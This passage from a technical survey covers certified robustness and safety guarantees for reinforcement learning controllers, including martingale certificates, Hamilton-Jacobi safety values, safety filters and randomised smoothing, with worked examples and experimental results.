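at every other state. The expected return from s is then at most h(s) − K. If a function f satisfies the reversed inequality, it is a *lower reward submartingale*, and the expected return is at least f(s) − K′. These conditions resemble the comparison principle, with an expectation over the noise in place of the worst or best disturbance. Without a discount factor, repeated updates may not converge. The proof therefore also requires that the expected length of a run is finite and that the function changes by a limited amount per step.

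To find such a function, Zhi and colleagues train a neural network on a grid of states. They then check the inequality at every grid point with a margin of

τ × L_h × (1 + L_f (1 + L_π))

where τ is the grid spacing and L_h, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the network, the dynamics and the policy. The margin covers the states between grid points. If the check fails anywhere, they add the failing states to the training data, refine the grid and try again.

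The check also replaces the reward at each state with the highest possible reward for the upper bound and the lowest for the lower bound. This doesn't loosen the bounds in CartPole, where a cart balances a pole and earns 1 at every step. In Hopper, it would make them much looser because the reward depends on speed. The upper bound would be no tighter than the highest reward multiplied by the expected length of the run.

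The largest system they tested, CartPole, has four state coordinates. The other three, including B1, have two each. For CartPole, they added either uniform noise of up to 0.2 or Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every coordinate. The average of 200 simulated runs from each starting state fell within the certified bounds. Training and checking a bound took 1,310 to 2,302 time units for CartPole and 546 to 1,225 for B1, but the paper doesn't specify the unit. Checking alone took 409 to 918 for CartPole and 41 to 280 for B1.

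This grid, like those used to compute the VFR, grows exponentially with the number of coordinates, so the method in this form can't be used on a legged robot.

These bounds cover the average over random noise, not the worst reading in the noise range. The difference between the two was large for Liu and colleagues' simulated car. To certify the worst case, one would replace the expectation over the noise with a minimum over all allowed readings. The comparison principle would again be the dynamic check.

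Zhi and colleagues also bound the probability that a single run returns less than c, for any c below the certified lower bound on the average. This tail bound requires the probability of a long run to fall exponentially with its length.

### Supermartingale certificates for violations

A *supermartingale* is a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value. The same idea can bound the probability of a safety violation. Suppose a function h is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and satisfies

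E[ h(next state) ] ≤ h(s)

at every safe state under every allowed disturbance. Then the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s is at most h(s).

The proof again works one step at a time. Let p_n(s) be the highest probability, over all allowed disturbances, of a violation within n steps of starting at s. p_0 is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, so it is at most h. p_{n+1}(s) is the highest expected value of p_n at the next state. If p_n ≤ h everywhere, this is at most the highest expected value of h there, which is at most h(s). The bound therefore holds for every n.

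For example, suppose a robot's tilt has levels from 0 to 10. It recovers for good at level 0 and falls at level 10. At each step in between, it tilts one level further with probability p and otherwise recovers one level. A disturbance can change p at every step but can't raise it above 0.4. The function h = 1.5^(level − 10) satisfies the conditions at levels 1 to 10, because its expected next value is at most 0.4 × 1.5h + 0.6 × h/1.5 = h. At level 0 the robot stays there, so h doesn't change. From level 2, the probability of a fall is therefore at most 1.5⁻⁸, or about 3.9 percent.

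This is the comparison principle for the violation reward from the first section, which is −1 at the first violation and 0 otherwise. The negative of that reward's worst-case value satisfies the conditions exactly, so it is a valid certificate. A learned approximation may violate them slightly at some states, so it still needs a check over the whole region.

### Verified bounds on disturbance gain

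Control theorists often measure robustness by how strongly a system amplifies disturbances. Let d be the disturbance at each step and e an error that the controller should keep small, such as the distance from an upright pose. The system has a *gain* of at most g if

Σ‖e‖² ≤ g² Σ‖d‖² + W(x₀)

where x₀ is the starting state and W is a non-negative function that is zero at the resting point. It is enough to prove, for every state and disturbance in the region, that

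W(next state) − W(x) ≤ g²‖d‖² − ‖e‖²

Summing this inequality over a run gives the gain bound, because the intermediate values of W cancel. Control theorists call W a *storage function*. If we treat the right-hand side as a reward, the inequality is the undiscounted comparison principle with f = −W.

This bound can be tight. Suppose x becomes 0.9x + d at each step, with e = x. The storage function W = 10x² proves a gain of 10, because the right side of the inequality exceeds the left by 0.9(x − 10d)², which is never negative. A constant push of d = 0.001 eventually holds x at 0.01, where the squared error is 100 times the squared push, the most the bound allows.

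Such a bound can also certify a return. If the reward is −‖e‖² and no disturbance is larger than d_max, the worst-case discounted return is at least

−W(x₀) − g² d_max²/(1 − γ)

The guarantee holds for runs of any length. It doesn't cover a reward for forward speed, so it suits balancing and tracking tasks better than Hopper.

*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) trains a controller and a storage function together and verifies them with α,β-CROWN. The method needs the equations of motion, a limit on the disturbance and a description of what is uncertain in the model. For instance, the description may limit the size of an unmodelled force to a fixed multiple of some known signal. The verifier treats this force as another input.

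During training, a gradient search looks for the states and disturbances that violate the inequality most, and the next update is meant to correct those violations. The search may miss some, so the proof comes from a separate verification at the end. The verifier checks that the gain inequality holds and that no allowed disturbance can push the state out of the region where W ≤ ρ. A search over ρ then finds the largest region for which both checks succeed. The same procedure can verify an existing controller if its parameters stay fixed.

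In two numerical examples, the regions from which the guarantee holds had up to 78 times the volume of those certified by a comparison method of an older type, which Junnarkar and colleagues derived. The older method replaces each known nonlinearity with a quadratic inequality, so its proof must also cover many systems that differ from the real one. α,β-CROWN works with the nonlinear equations directly.

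Their verification leaves out a small neighbourhood of the resting point, because the verifier proves only strict inequalities and both sides are zero at that point. With their setting, the neighbourhood has a radius of about 0.03 in the combined space of states and disturbances. A well-controlled system spends much of its time near the resting point, so a complete proof needs a separate argument for this neighbourhood.

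### Set propagation through a learned model

The one-step methods need a suitable function f or W, which may be hard to find for a legged robot. Another approach starts from a known state and follows every possible disturbed run forward in time. *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) does this for false sensor readings, using a method called CAROL. CAROL takes a policy, a learned model of the dynamics, a set of starting states and the largest allowed error in each reading.

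At each step, CAROL widens the current box of states by the sensor error to get all possible readings. It passes these through the policy to get a box of actions, then passes the states and actions through the model to get boxes of next states and rewards. Finally, it widens the results by a margin ε_E for the model's error. After T steps, the sum of the lowest rewards is a lower bound on the return from the starting state, and CAROL averages these bounds over many starting states.

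Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a system that starts at s = 1 and moves to s + a plus noise with mean zero. The reward is s + a, and the policy sets the action equal to its reading of the state, which may be wrong by up to 0.5. The first action lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so, apart from the noise, the next state lies between 1.5 and 2.5 and the second action between 1 and 3. The total reward over two steps is between 4 and 8, compared with 6 when the readings are correct. Both ends are attainable, so 4 is the exact disturbance gap over two steps.

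CAROL can also train a policy to be easier to certify. It penalises the difference between the ordinary reward and the certified lower bound when it exceeds a chosen limit. Training uses fast interval propagation over a single step and takes about twice as long per step as the underlying algorithm, MBPO. The final evaluation uses CROWN, a tighter form of linear bound propagation.

The tests covered four MuJoCo robots (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant), which are much larger systems than those in the martingale experiments. But the certified runs are short. With a reading error of only 1/255 per coordinate, the bounds were no longer good after 10 steps for Ant and 20 for HalfCheetah, while a full run has 1,000 steps. With γ = 0.99, the first 10 steps account for only 9.6 percent of the total discount weight. Adding the discounted minimum of a certified f over the final box could bound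 the full return, but this again requires a suitable f.

### Why bounds loosen with the horizon

Interval propagation loses information about feedback because it treats the state and the action as independent. Suppose the next state is s + a, and the policy tries to return to zero by setting a to minus its reading of s. If readings are wrong by at most 0.5, the true state stays within 0.5 of zero from the first step onward. But with a box of radius R around zero, interval propagation allows actions of up to R + 0.5 in either direction, so the next box has radius 2R + 0.5. Starting from exactly zero, the radius is 0.5 after one step, 1.5 after two and 511.5 after ten.

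Linear bounds avoid the problem in this example because they keep the relationship between state and action, and the two cancel. In a neural network, the linear approximations add new errors at every step, and these may grow in later steps. The one-step methods don't accumulate errors this way because they prove one inequality and apply it as often as necessary. However, the proof has to cover every state in the region, not just those reachable from one starting state.

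Errors in CAROL's learned model add another difficulty. Let R̂ be the average certified reward over N sampled starts. The main theorem guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that the worst-case return over T steps is at least

R̂ − √(Var/(δN)) − [1 − (1 − δ_E)^T] × C

Here Var is the variance of the certified reward across samples, and δ_E is the probability that the model's error exceeds ε_E in one step. The experiments use 25 starts, so at 95 percent confidence the second term is about 0.89 standard deviations.

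The third term is more serious. In the experiments, the error margin holds with probability 0.90 per step. It holds for all ten steps with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, so the theorem subtracts 65 percent of C. Over twenty steps, it subtracts 88 percent. The charts show R̂ per step without subtracting the second or third term, so the plotted values aren't complete lower bounds on the real robot's return.

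C limits the damage when the model's error exceeds ε_E. It depends on how fast state errors grow, and an error that doubles at every step grows about a thousandfold in ten steps. The printed formula also makes C too small in general. It multiplies state errors by L_E L_π at each step, where L_E and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the model and the policy. If the policy always takes the same action, L_π = 0, so old errors would vanish under this formula. But if the next state is s + a, old errors remain and new ones add to them. A factor of L_E (1 + L_π) would cover the state's effect both directly and through the policy.

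The theorem also assumes the error margin holds with the stated probability at every state and action. Yang and colleagues measure model error on recorded transitions, which may not include the states an attacker would lead the system into.

### Certified and attacked returns

Yang and colleagues compare CAROL with MBPO and SA-PPO. SA-PPO, developed by Zhang and colleagues, penalises changes in the action when the reading changes. The table shows average returns over 100 full runs, first without an attack and then with one designed to change the policy's actions as much as possible.

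| Task and reading error | MBPO | SA-PPO | CAROL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,246 → 2,874 | 3,424 → 3,214 | 3,290 → 3,201 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 3,816 → 3,617 | 4,272 → 4,444 | 3,784 → 3,774 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.075 | 7,706 → 2,315 | 3,194 → 3,232 | 5,822 → 3,962 |
| Ant, 0.05 | 4,052 → 406 | 5,369 → 5,327 | 5,697 → 5,362 |

CAROL clearly improves on MBPO in Ant, losing 6 percent of its return while MBPO loses 90 percent. In Walker2d, SA-PPO's return rises under attack by nearly five standard errors. Leaving the readings unchanged would have produced a lower return, so this attack can't be the worst case.

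These returns can't be compared directly with the certified values because the attacks last for full runs and use reading errors 13 to 19 times as large as the 1/255 in the main certification tests. A fairer comparison in the appendix plots the certified bound and the attacked return from the same starting state over increasing horizons. The certified bound is always lower, and the difference grows with the horizon. The appendix gives two possible explanations: the attack may be too weak to reveal the worst case, or the certificate may become too pessimistic as approximation and model errors accumulate. The true worst-case return probably lies between the two values, but this isn't certain because the bound depends on the learned model.

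### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to every sensor reading before passing it to the policy. A small attack on the readings shifts the distribution of noisy readings only slightly, so every run that was likely before the attack is still fairly likely. This limits how far the average return can fall. The method needs neither a model of the dynamics nor access to the policy's internal calculations.

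*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to policies with discrete actions. A budget ε limits the combined size of all the attacker's changes to the readings during a run. The method runs the noisy policy many times without an attack and records the returns. It then finds the lowest average return possible if the attack changes the distribution of runs by no more than the budget allows.

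There are several ways to measure this change. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the change is at most ε²/(2σ²). The lower bound on the average return is then

max over ν > 0 of { −ν ln E[exp(−J/ν)] − ν ε²/(2σ²) }

where J is the return of an unattacked run with noise. Suppose J is 100 in 90 percent of runs and 0 in the others, so the average is 90. If ε is half of σ, the formula certifies an average of at least 72 under any attack within the budget.

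Every positive ν gives a valid lower bound, so a poor choice only loosens it. Mu and colleagues use a small sample of runs to choose the optimisation parameters and a larger, fresh sample to calculate the bound with a confidence margin. The resulting certificate holds with a stated probability. They also extend the method to attacks that change a limited number of the policy's actions.

The guarantee covers the smoothed policy, including its noise, so it no longer applies if an operator removes the noise after certification. The observation theorem of Ying and colleagues has a similar limitation. If the noise itself makes the robot fall, the certificate is still valid, but the certified return will be low.

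A total budget also allows much less error than a limit per step. An error of 1/255 in each of Hopper's eleven coordinates for 1,000 steps requires a total budget of √11,000/255, or about 0.41. If this is half of σ, as in the example, σ is 0.82. The noise on the tilt reading would then typically be about four times the 0.2 radians that count as a fall. With less noise, the certified return drops quickly. The budget needed for a fixed error per step grows with the square root of the number of steps, so the horizon matters here too.

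## How does a safety value function identify states that stay safe under any allowed disturbance?

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*, a method from control theory, assigns each state a value equal to the smallest safety margin the system will ever have from there, rather than a sum of rewards. The sign of this value indicates whether the system stays safe.

### The smallest margin

Let m(s) be a *safety margin*, a number that is negative if state s is a failure and zero or positive otherwise. For a car approaching a wall, it can be the distance to the wall in metres, with negative numbers for positions beyond it. For a fixed policy that starts in state s, the worst-case *safety value* is

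V⁻(s) = smallest m(sₜ) over all times t and all allowed disturbances

Starting from s, the policy never fails under any allowed disturbance if V⁻(s) ≥ 0, and fails under at least one if V⁻(s) < 0. V⁺(s) is the smallest margin under the most favourable disturbance. In this section, both symbols stand for margins, not returns.

The *optimal safety value* V*(s) is the highest V⁻(s) that any policy can achieve. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formulates it as a zero-sum game in which the controller maximizes the smallest margin and the disturbance minimizes it. In continuous time, V* solves the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs partial differential equation. Traditional solvers work on a grid of states and, according to Ganai and colleagues, have been practical only for systems with at most six state dimensions.

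### A braking car

A car drives towards a wall at 10 m/s. Its brakes can slow it by up to 5 m/s², and a disturbance, such as a slope, can add or remove up to 1 m/s². A car that slows at a rate b from speed v travels v²/(2b) before it stops. With full braking, it needs 100/8 = 12.5 m if the disturbance always works against the brakes, 10 m without a disturbance, and 100/12 ≈ 8.3 m if the disturbance always helps. If the car starts x metres from the wall, its worst-case safety value is x − 12.5 and its best-case value is x − 8.3.

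At 15 m from the wall, the car stops in time under every allowed disturbance, and at 8 m it always hits the wall. Between 8.3 and 12.5 m, the outcome depends on the disturbance. At 11 m, for example, an undisturbed car stops 1 m before the wall and would pass an ordinary test, but the worst disturbance would carry it 1.5 m too far.

The width of this band, about 4.2 m, is the disturbance gap V⁺ − V⁻. In general, safety depends on the disturbance wherever V⁺ is at least zero but smaller than the gap. An upper bound B on the gap again gives V⁻ ≥ V − B, where V is the undisturbed value, here x − 10. This test accepts the car only at 14.2 m or more, although 12.5 m is enough, because the gap includes the 1.7 m that a helpful disturbance would save, which doesn't affect the worst case.

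The gap also depends on the policy. If the policy brakes at only 3 m/s², the car needs 25 m in the worst case and 12.5 m in the best, so the gap grows to 12.5 m. At a distance of 20 m, this policy has a worst-case value of −5, while V* is 7.5. A positive V* means some policy can keep the car safe, but the policy in use may still crash, so certifying it requires its own V⁻.

The states with V⁻ ≥ 0 form a *robust invariant set*, meaning that under this policy no allowed disturbance can push the system out of it. The states with V* ≥ 0 form the largest such set that any policy can achieve. A car moving at 10 m/s is in this largest set if it is at least 12.5 m from the wall.

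### The one-step equations

Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances*, derive one-step equations for both values. If s′ is the next state after action a and disturbance d, then

V⁻(s) = min { m(s), min over d of V⁻(s′) }

V*(s) = min { m(s), max over a of min over d of V*(s′) }

The smallest margin from now on is the lower of the current margin and the smallest margin from the next step on. In the first equation, the policy has already fixed the action.

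The order of the maximum and minimum lets the disturbance react to the action the controller has just chosen, as Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*. Suppose a robot can step left or right, and a push in the same direction knocks it over. If the disturbance moves second, it can always knock the robot over, but if the controller moves second, it can always step the other way and stay upright. A guarantee should assume the disturbance moves second, since an engineer rarely knows the next push in advance.

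These equations don't determine the value uniquely, which is a drawback for learning. For a car that stays parked 5 m from a wall, the first equation becomes V = min{5, V}, and every number up to 5 satisfies it. A learning algorithm that starts with an estimate of 0 would never correct that estimate. The worst-case update T⁻ for returns avoids this problem because it is a *contraction*, meaning that each application shrinks the error.

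A proof doesn't require uniqueness. Suppose a function f satisfies f(s) ≤ m(s) and f(s) ≤ f(s′) for every state and allowed disturbance. Then f can't decrease along a run and never exceeds the margin, so f(s) ≤ V⁻(s). This is the comparison principle again, with a minimum instead of a sum.

### What discounting changes

The most common way to obtain a contraction is to mix in the current margin at every step. For a fixed policy, the discounted value U satisfies

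U(s) = (1 − γ) m(s) + γ min { m(s), min over d of U(s′) }

Li and colleagues prove that this update is a contraction and that U approaches V⁻ as γ approaches 1. For any γ below 1, U can overestimate V⁻ but never underestimate it, because the update replaces part of the true value with m(s), which is never lower than the true value.

*λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets γ as the probability that the run continues. For the braking car, U is then the average distance to the wall when the run ends, which happens at a random time and sometimes before the car has come closest to the wall. With a time step of 0.1 s and γ = 0.99, the worst-case U is about x − 11.46. A car that starts at 12 m therefore has a discounted value of +0.54 and looks safe, but its true value is −0.5. With γ = 0.999, the apparent limit is 12.39 m, much closer to the correct 12.5 m, but a certificate based on the sign of U would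 still accept some cars that can crash.

Another formula shrinks future margins towards zero instead:

W(s) = min { m(s), γ min over d of W(s′) }

Its solution W is the smallest γᵗ m(sₜ) along the worst run. Since γᵗ is positive, it doesn't change the sign of the margin, so W is negative exactly when a failure is possible. For the car at 12 m, W is about −0.39. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, study the continuous-time version without disturbances. They prove that the update is a contraction and that its unique solution is the discounted value they started from.

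W has the correct sign, but it loses information about the size of the margin in safe states. Over an unlimited run, γᵗ m(sₜ) shrinks to zero however large the margin is, so every safe state has W = 0. A state that leads to a failure with margin −1 after 1,000 steps has W ≈ −0.00004 if γ = 0.99, and a neural network would need extraordinary accuracy to distinguish it from a safe state. U keeps information about the size of the margin, and according to Ganai and colleagues, its update also converges faster.

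When transitions are random, the discounted equation in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* averages the value over possible next states, so a positive value does not rule out failure. For example, if the next state has a safety value of 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 otherwise, the average is 0.8, but one run in ten fails. The sign guarantees safety on every run only if the value is a minimum over every possible outcome.

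### Policy iteration towards the largest safe set

Li and colleagues compute the optimal value by alternating two steps. They evaluate the current policy against its worst disturbance, then change the policy to take the action with the highest worst-case value in each state. Each round can only raise the policy's value, so the set of states that count as safe never shrinks.

In the braking example, the policy that brakes at 3 m/s² is safe if the car starts at least 25 m from the wall. Harder braking leaves the car slower and farther from the wall at the next step, so the first round of policy improvement switches to full braking. This reduces the minimum safe distance to 12.5 m, and further rounds change nothing.

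The convergence proof covers finite sets of states and actions. Because it concerns the discounted value, the limit can include a few states outside the true invariant set unless γ is close enough to 1. For continuous systems, Li and colleagues train three neural networks: one estimates the safety value, one controls the system to raise it, and one chooses disturbances to lower it. The proof doesn't extend to these networks.

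The first test of the method used a point moving along a line, a case where the correct answer can be calculated. The control can accelerate the point by up to 1 in either direction and the disturbance by up to 0.5, while position and speed must both stay between −2 and 2. At speed 1, the point needs a distance of 0.5 to stop without a disturbance and 1 under the worst disturbance. The boundaries of the learned sets closely matched the true ones with and without disturbances.

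A policy that only maximises the safety margin would be useless for most tasks, since a car gets the largest margin by staying far from every wall. Li and colleagues therefore train a separate task policy for reward and require its actions to have a non-negative safety value. They enforce this with one penalty weight on the average safety value, so a high value in one state can offset a negative value in another.

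In the experiments, this policy had to keep a pole within 0.2 radians of upright on a moving cart, and keep a simulated drone between heights of 0.5 and 1.5 while it followed a circle. The disturbance could be half as strong as the controls. Over five training runs per task, the final policies had no violations under the learned adversary, while two earlier algorithms had many. But that adversary was trained alongside Li and colleagues' own policy, and a new one trained against the finished policy would have been a harder test. Many violations also occurred during training, so Li and colleagues recommend training only in simulation.

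### Controller-adversary training in larger systems

Training a controller and an adversary together can be unstable because each keeps changing the problem the other must solve. *MAGICS* (2024) accounts for this interaction in its updates and proves that training converges if it starts near a suitable equilibrium. The paper applies the method to a simulated half-cheetah with six controlled joints, with the adversary exerting torques on its paws. The guarantee is only local, so a very different disturbance might still do more harm than the one the adversary has learned.

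The survey by Ganai and colleagues lists learned safety values for systems with up to 112 dimensions, but only up to 10 for the methods it classifies as handling adversarial disturbances. Oh and colleagues have since trained a controller and an adversary on a simulated four-legged robot with 36 dimensions. Their method requires only a simulator that returns the next state, not the equations of motion.

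The result serves as a *safety filter*, which changes another policy's actions when necessary. This filter chooses the action closest to the proposed one that keeps the worst-case safety value from dropping too fast, for example by more than 10 percent per step. An older type of filter doesn't change the policy's actions until the next one could make the value negative, and then switches to the safest known action.

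In 50 simulated trials against a trained adversary, the robot stayed safe in 100 percent of runs with the new filter, 38 percent with the older one and 16 percent with no filter. With exact safety values, both filters would keep the robot safe when starting from any state in the largest invariant set. The older filter's failures therefore probably come from errors in the learned functions, which matter more when the filter waits until the last moment to intervene.

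### How conservative is a fixed bound?

All these guarantees depend on the bound on the disturbance. For the braking car, a bound of 2 m/s² raises the required distance from 12.5 to 16.7 m, and a bound of 4 m/s² raises it to 50 m. At 5 m/s² the disturbance can cancel the brakes, so no distance is enough. These figures assume that the disturbance stays at its maximum until the car stops. If a disturbance of 1 m/s² lasts only the first half second, the car needs 10.9 m.

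A smaller disturbance bound is less restrictive, but the guarantee then doesn't cover stronger disturbances. If part of the uncertainty comes from a learned model of the dynamics, the safety margin can depend on the model's uncertainty. *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) estimates a distribution of safety values and requires a chosen quantile to be safe. If the quantile indicates danger during training, a backup policy takes over. The required margin shrinks as the model improves, but the stated probability of safety is only as reliable as the model's uncertainty estimate.

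### Disturbances that change from place to place

Wind between tall buildings may be strong near the ground and weak above the roofs. A drone that plans for the strongest wind everywhere may not fly at all, but if it plans only for the wind it measures now, it may descend into a gust it can't handle.

Tonkens, Yip and colleagues (2025), in *From Space to Time*, treat a disturbance that varies over space as one that varies over time. As the drone moves, it experiences a change in position as a change in wind strength. If the wind changes by at most L per unit of distance and the state changes at a rate of at most M, the wind changes by at most L × M per second. Before the flight, Tonkens and colleagues compute safety values for disturbances that grow at various rates. During the flight, the drone estimates the current wind strength d and its rate of increase, which give the time until the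 wind could reach its maximum:

time to return = (d_max − d) / rate of increase

Before the wind reaches its maximum strength, the drone must be able to reach a region where it can stay safe even in the strongest wind, such as the open air above the buildings. If the wind strength is 0.15 and can rise by 0.3 per second to a maximum of 0.75, the drone has two seconds. If the wind strength can rise by 1.5 per second, the drone has only 0.4 seconds.

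A filter that always assumes the highest possible rate, L × M, keeps its guarantee but is very cautious. The filter in the experiments uses the rate it has recently measured, which permits more flying, but the guarantee no longer applies if the wind starts to rise faster.

Tonkens and colleagues tested the filters on a simulated drone with four state coordinates and randomised winds. They used safety values computed on a grid and others learned with DeepReach, which trains a neural network to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. For each controller, they simulated 50 flights of up to 1,000 steps, each with ten goals.

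| Controller | Flights with a violation | Average closest distance to goals | Average steps before failure or end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest wind everywhere, grid | 0% | 1.95 | 1,000 |
| Current wind persists, grid | 96% | 1.09 | 415 |
| Current wind persists, learned | 90% | 1.19 | 472 |
| Wind keeps rising, grid | 2% | 0.78 | 993 |
| Wind keeps rising, learned | 34% | 1.02 | 781 |

The worst-case controller never failed, but the drone often never left its initial safe area. With grid values, the new method came much closer to the goals and had a violation in only one flight. With learned values, it had a violation in 17 flights, many of them outside the windy areas. Tonkens and colleagues attribute this mostly to errors in the learned value function, which no choice of disturbance bound can fix.

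The experimenters also flew a small real drone through a model city built from boxes. It crashed in four of five flights under the assumption of constant wind and in none of five with the new method. They added the disturbance to the velocity readings instead of using real wind, so the result is evidence about false readings rather than flight in turbulent air.

### Disturbances with a limited total effort

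A fixed bound also poorly describes disturbances that are strong but brief. So, Yu and Fan (2026), in *LEAP-CBF*, instead ask how much total disturbance it takes to cause a failure. For a fixed fallback policy, they define the *least-effort adversarial potential* (LEAP) of a state as

J(s) = smallest total effort of any disturbance that leads from s to failure

The user chooses how to measure effort. One option is the strength of the disturbance added up over time.

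For the braking car, the way to cause a crash with the least total effort is one hard shove at the start, because the extra speed then has the longest time to act. A very brief shove that adds u m/s makes the car stop after (10 + u)²/10 metres. If the car starts 12.5 m from the wall, u has to be about 1.18 m/s to cause a crash, so J is 1.18. A car that starts 12.1 m from the wall is safe if the total effort stays below 1 m/s.

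This guarantee and the one with the fixed bound cover different disturbances. From 12.1 m, the car survives a shove of 9 m/s² for a tenth of a second, which is nine times the fixed bound, but it hits the wall under a steady disturbance of 1 m/s², which adds up to an effort of 2.5 m/s over 2.5 seconds. From 12.5 m, it survives the steady disturbance but crashes under a shove of 13 m/s² for a tenth of a second.

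J also measures something different from V*. The size of V* depends on the chosen margin, which is often a distance. When a robot has just passed an obstacle, V* can be small because the robot is still close to it, while J is large because only a large disturbance could turn the robot around and make it collide.

In the safety filter by So and colleagues, which uses J with a budget D, the task policy acts while J is above D, and the fallback policy takes over once J falls to D or below. If J is finite and continuous, a run that starts with J ≥ D can't fail as long as the total disturbance effort stays below D. If such a run did fail, the fallback policy would have been in control since the last time J crossed D. The disturbance effort from that moment to the failure would then be at least D, which contradicts the assumption that the total stays below D.

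The budget covers the whole run, so a steady wind of 0.1 m/s² uses up a budget of 1 m/s in ten seconds. But the proof only requires the effort since J last crossed the threshold to stay below D, so light wind does not break the guarantee while J remains above the threshold.

Total effort is the sum of the effort at each step, so ordinary reinforcement learning can estimate it. So and colleagues train an adversary to cause failures with as little effort as possible, then train the fallback policy to avoid states where little effort is enough to cause failure. They report that one round of these two steps was enough in all their experiments. If the adversary misses the attack that takes the least effort, the estimate of J is too large and the filter may intervene too late.

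The experiments compared LEAP with several filters, including a Hamilton-Jacobi filter with a fixed disturbance bound, using 200 random seeds per configuration. In one task, a robot with a top speed of 0.6 m/s had to cross a crowd of five agents that normally moved at 0.9 m/s and sometimes veered towards it. The Hamilton-Jacobi filter allowed too many collisions with small bounds and kept the robot from making progress with large ones. LEAP achieved a better combination of safety and completed crossings than the Hamilton-Jacobi filter did with any bound tested. In a task with delayed motor responses, the Hamilton-Jacobi filter was competitive at moderate delays but much worse at long ones.

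In a hardware test, a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot had to pass four waypoints while a small drone made random turns towards it. LEAP again performed best, followed by the Hamilton-Jacobi filter. So and colleagues prove their theorems for the exact J and don't claim that the guarantees extend to the learned estimate that controlled the robot.

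## What happens to the guarantee when the value function is only approximate?

Errors in a learned value function can make a safety filter fail, as they apparently did in Tonkens and colleagues' simulated flights. To correct for these errors, we need a bound on their size. We can't measure them directly because the true value function is unknown, but we can calculate the Bellman residual, which depends only on the learned function, the reward and the dynamics.

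### From residual to value error

Let V be the true value function, f the learned one and T the one-step update, so that V = TV. Write ‖g‖ for the largest absolute value of a function g over all states, and suppose that ‖Tf − f‖ ≤ δ. Since T shrinks the largest difference between two functions to at most γ times its previous size,

‖f − V‖ ≤ ‖f − Tf‖ + ‖Tf − TV‖ ≤ δ + γ‖f − V‖

Rearranging gives a bound on the uniform value error:

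‖f − V‖ ≤ δ/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, a residual of 0.01 allows a value error of up to 1. The derivation requires only that T is a contraction, so it also holds for the worst-case update T⁻ and the best-case update T⁺.

With a discount factor of 0.99, the error in f can be 100 times the residual. If f is too high by 1 in every state, Tf is too high by 0.99, and the residual is only 0.01. The Bellman equation compares each state's value with the next state's, so an error that both share almost cancels.

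Only overestimates can invalidate a lower bound on the worst-case return. If f ≤ T⁻f + δ at every state, then f − δ/(1 − γ) passes the test of the comparison principle and therefore lies below V⁻. In the example of the robot that a disturbance can knock over with probability 0.01 per step, a proposed value of 51 for standing failed the test because T⁻f was 50.985. The shortfall is δ = 0.015, so subtracting δ/(1 − γ) = 1.5 gives a valid lower bound of 49.5, compared with the true worst-case value of 50.25.

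For some robots, training can't make the residual small everywhere. Suppose Hopper's value drops by 200 between a posture from which it recovers and a slightly steeper one from which it falls. The usual neural networks are continuous functions, so the network must be wrong by at least 100 somewhere near the drop. An error of 100 implies a residual of at least 100 × 0.01 = 1 somewhere. A certificate based on the uniform value error therefore can't guarantee an error below 100 for this robot.

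### The effect on the VFR and the disturbance gap

Let ε now stand for the uniform value error instead of the TV distance. The highest value of f is within ε of the highest value of V, and the same holds for the lowest values, so

VFR ≤ (highest f − lowest f) + 2ε

The full 2ε is necessary when f is too low by ε at the best state and too high by ε at the worst one. Finding the extremes of f still requires a search, but f is a known formula, so bound propagation can give limits on them.

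The robot that gets up ten steps after a fall has a VFR of about 9.6. If ε is 5, the estimated range could be anything from 0 to 19.6, and the corrected upper bound would lie between 10 and 29.6. With γ = 0.99, a residual of 0.05, only 5% of the robot's reward per step, is enough to allow an ε of 5.

The error in the VFR may weaken the guarantee less than the error in V(s). For a TV distance of 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the lost return is at most 0.099 × VFR. With ε = 5, the error in the VFR adds about 1 to this bound, while the error in V(s) lowers the guaranteed undisturbed value by 5. An operator can avoid most of the second error by estimating V(s) from many runs that start in s.

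The disturbance gap is estimated from two learned functions, one for V⁺ and one for V⁻. If their uniform errors are ε⁺ and ε⁻, the true gap is at most the estimated gap plus ε⁺ + ε⁻. The errors cancel only if both functions are wrong in the same direction, and training them separately does not ensure this.

### The sign of a safety value

If a learned safety value f is within ε of V⁻, then V⁻ is at least f − ε. A state is therefore guaranteed to be safe if its estimate is above ε, but a smaller positive estimate is not enough to prove safety.

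For the braking car at 10 m/s, the worst-case value is x − 12.5, where x is the distance to the wall in metres. Suppose ε is 1 m. If the network overestimates the value by 1 m, it gives a positive value to a car at 12 m, which the worst disturbance would carry half a metre past the wall. With the threshold raised to 1, the same network accepts cars only beyond 12.5 m, which is correct. An exact network accepts them only beyond 13.5 m, and one that underestimates the value by 1 m accepts them only beyond 14.5 m.

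Getting ε from a residual is harder for safety values than for returns because the undiscounted safety equation isn't a contraction, so residuals add up from step to step. The car needs 25 steps of 0.1 s to stop, so a residual of 0.01 m can make the estimate at most 0.26 m too high. For a robot that has to stay safe indefinitely, the total has no limit.

Discounting restores the bound δ/(1 − γ), but the discounted value U is itself higher than V⁻. The threshold has to cover both errors.

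| Discount factor | Error from discounting | Error from a residual of 0.01 m | Threshold needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.04 m | 1 m | 2.04 m |
| 0.999 | 0.11 m | 10 m | 10.11 m |

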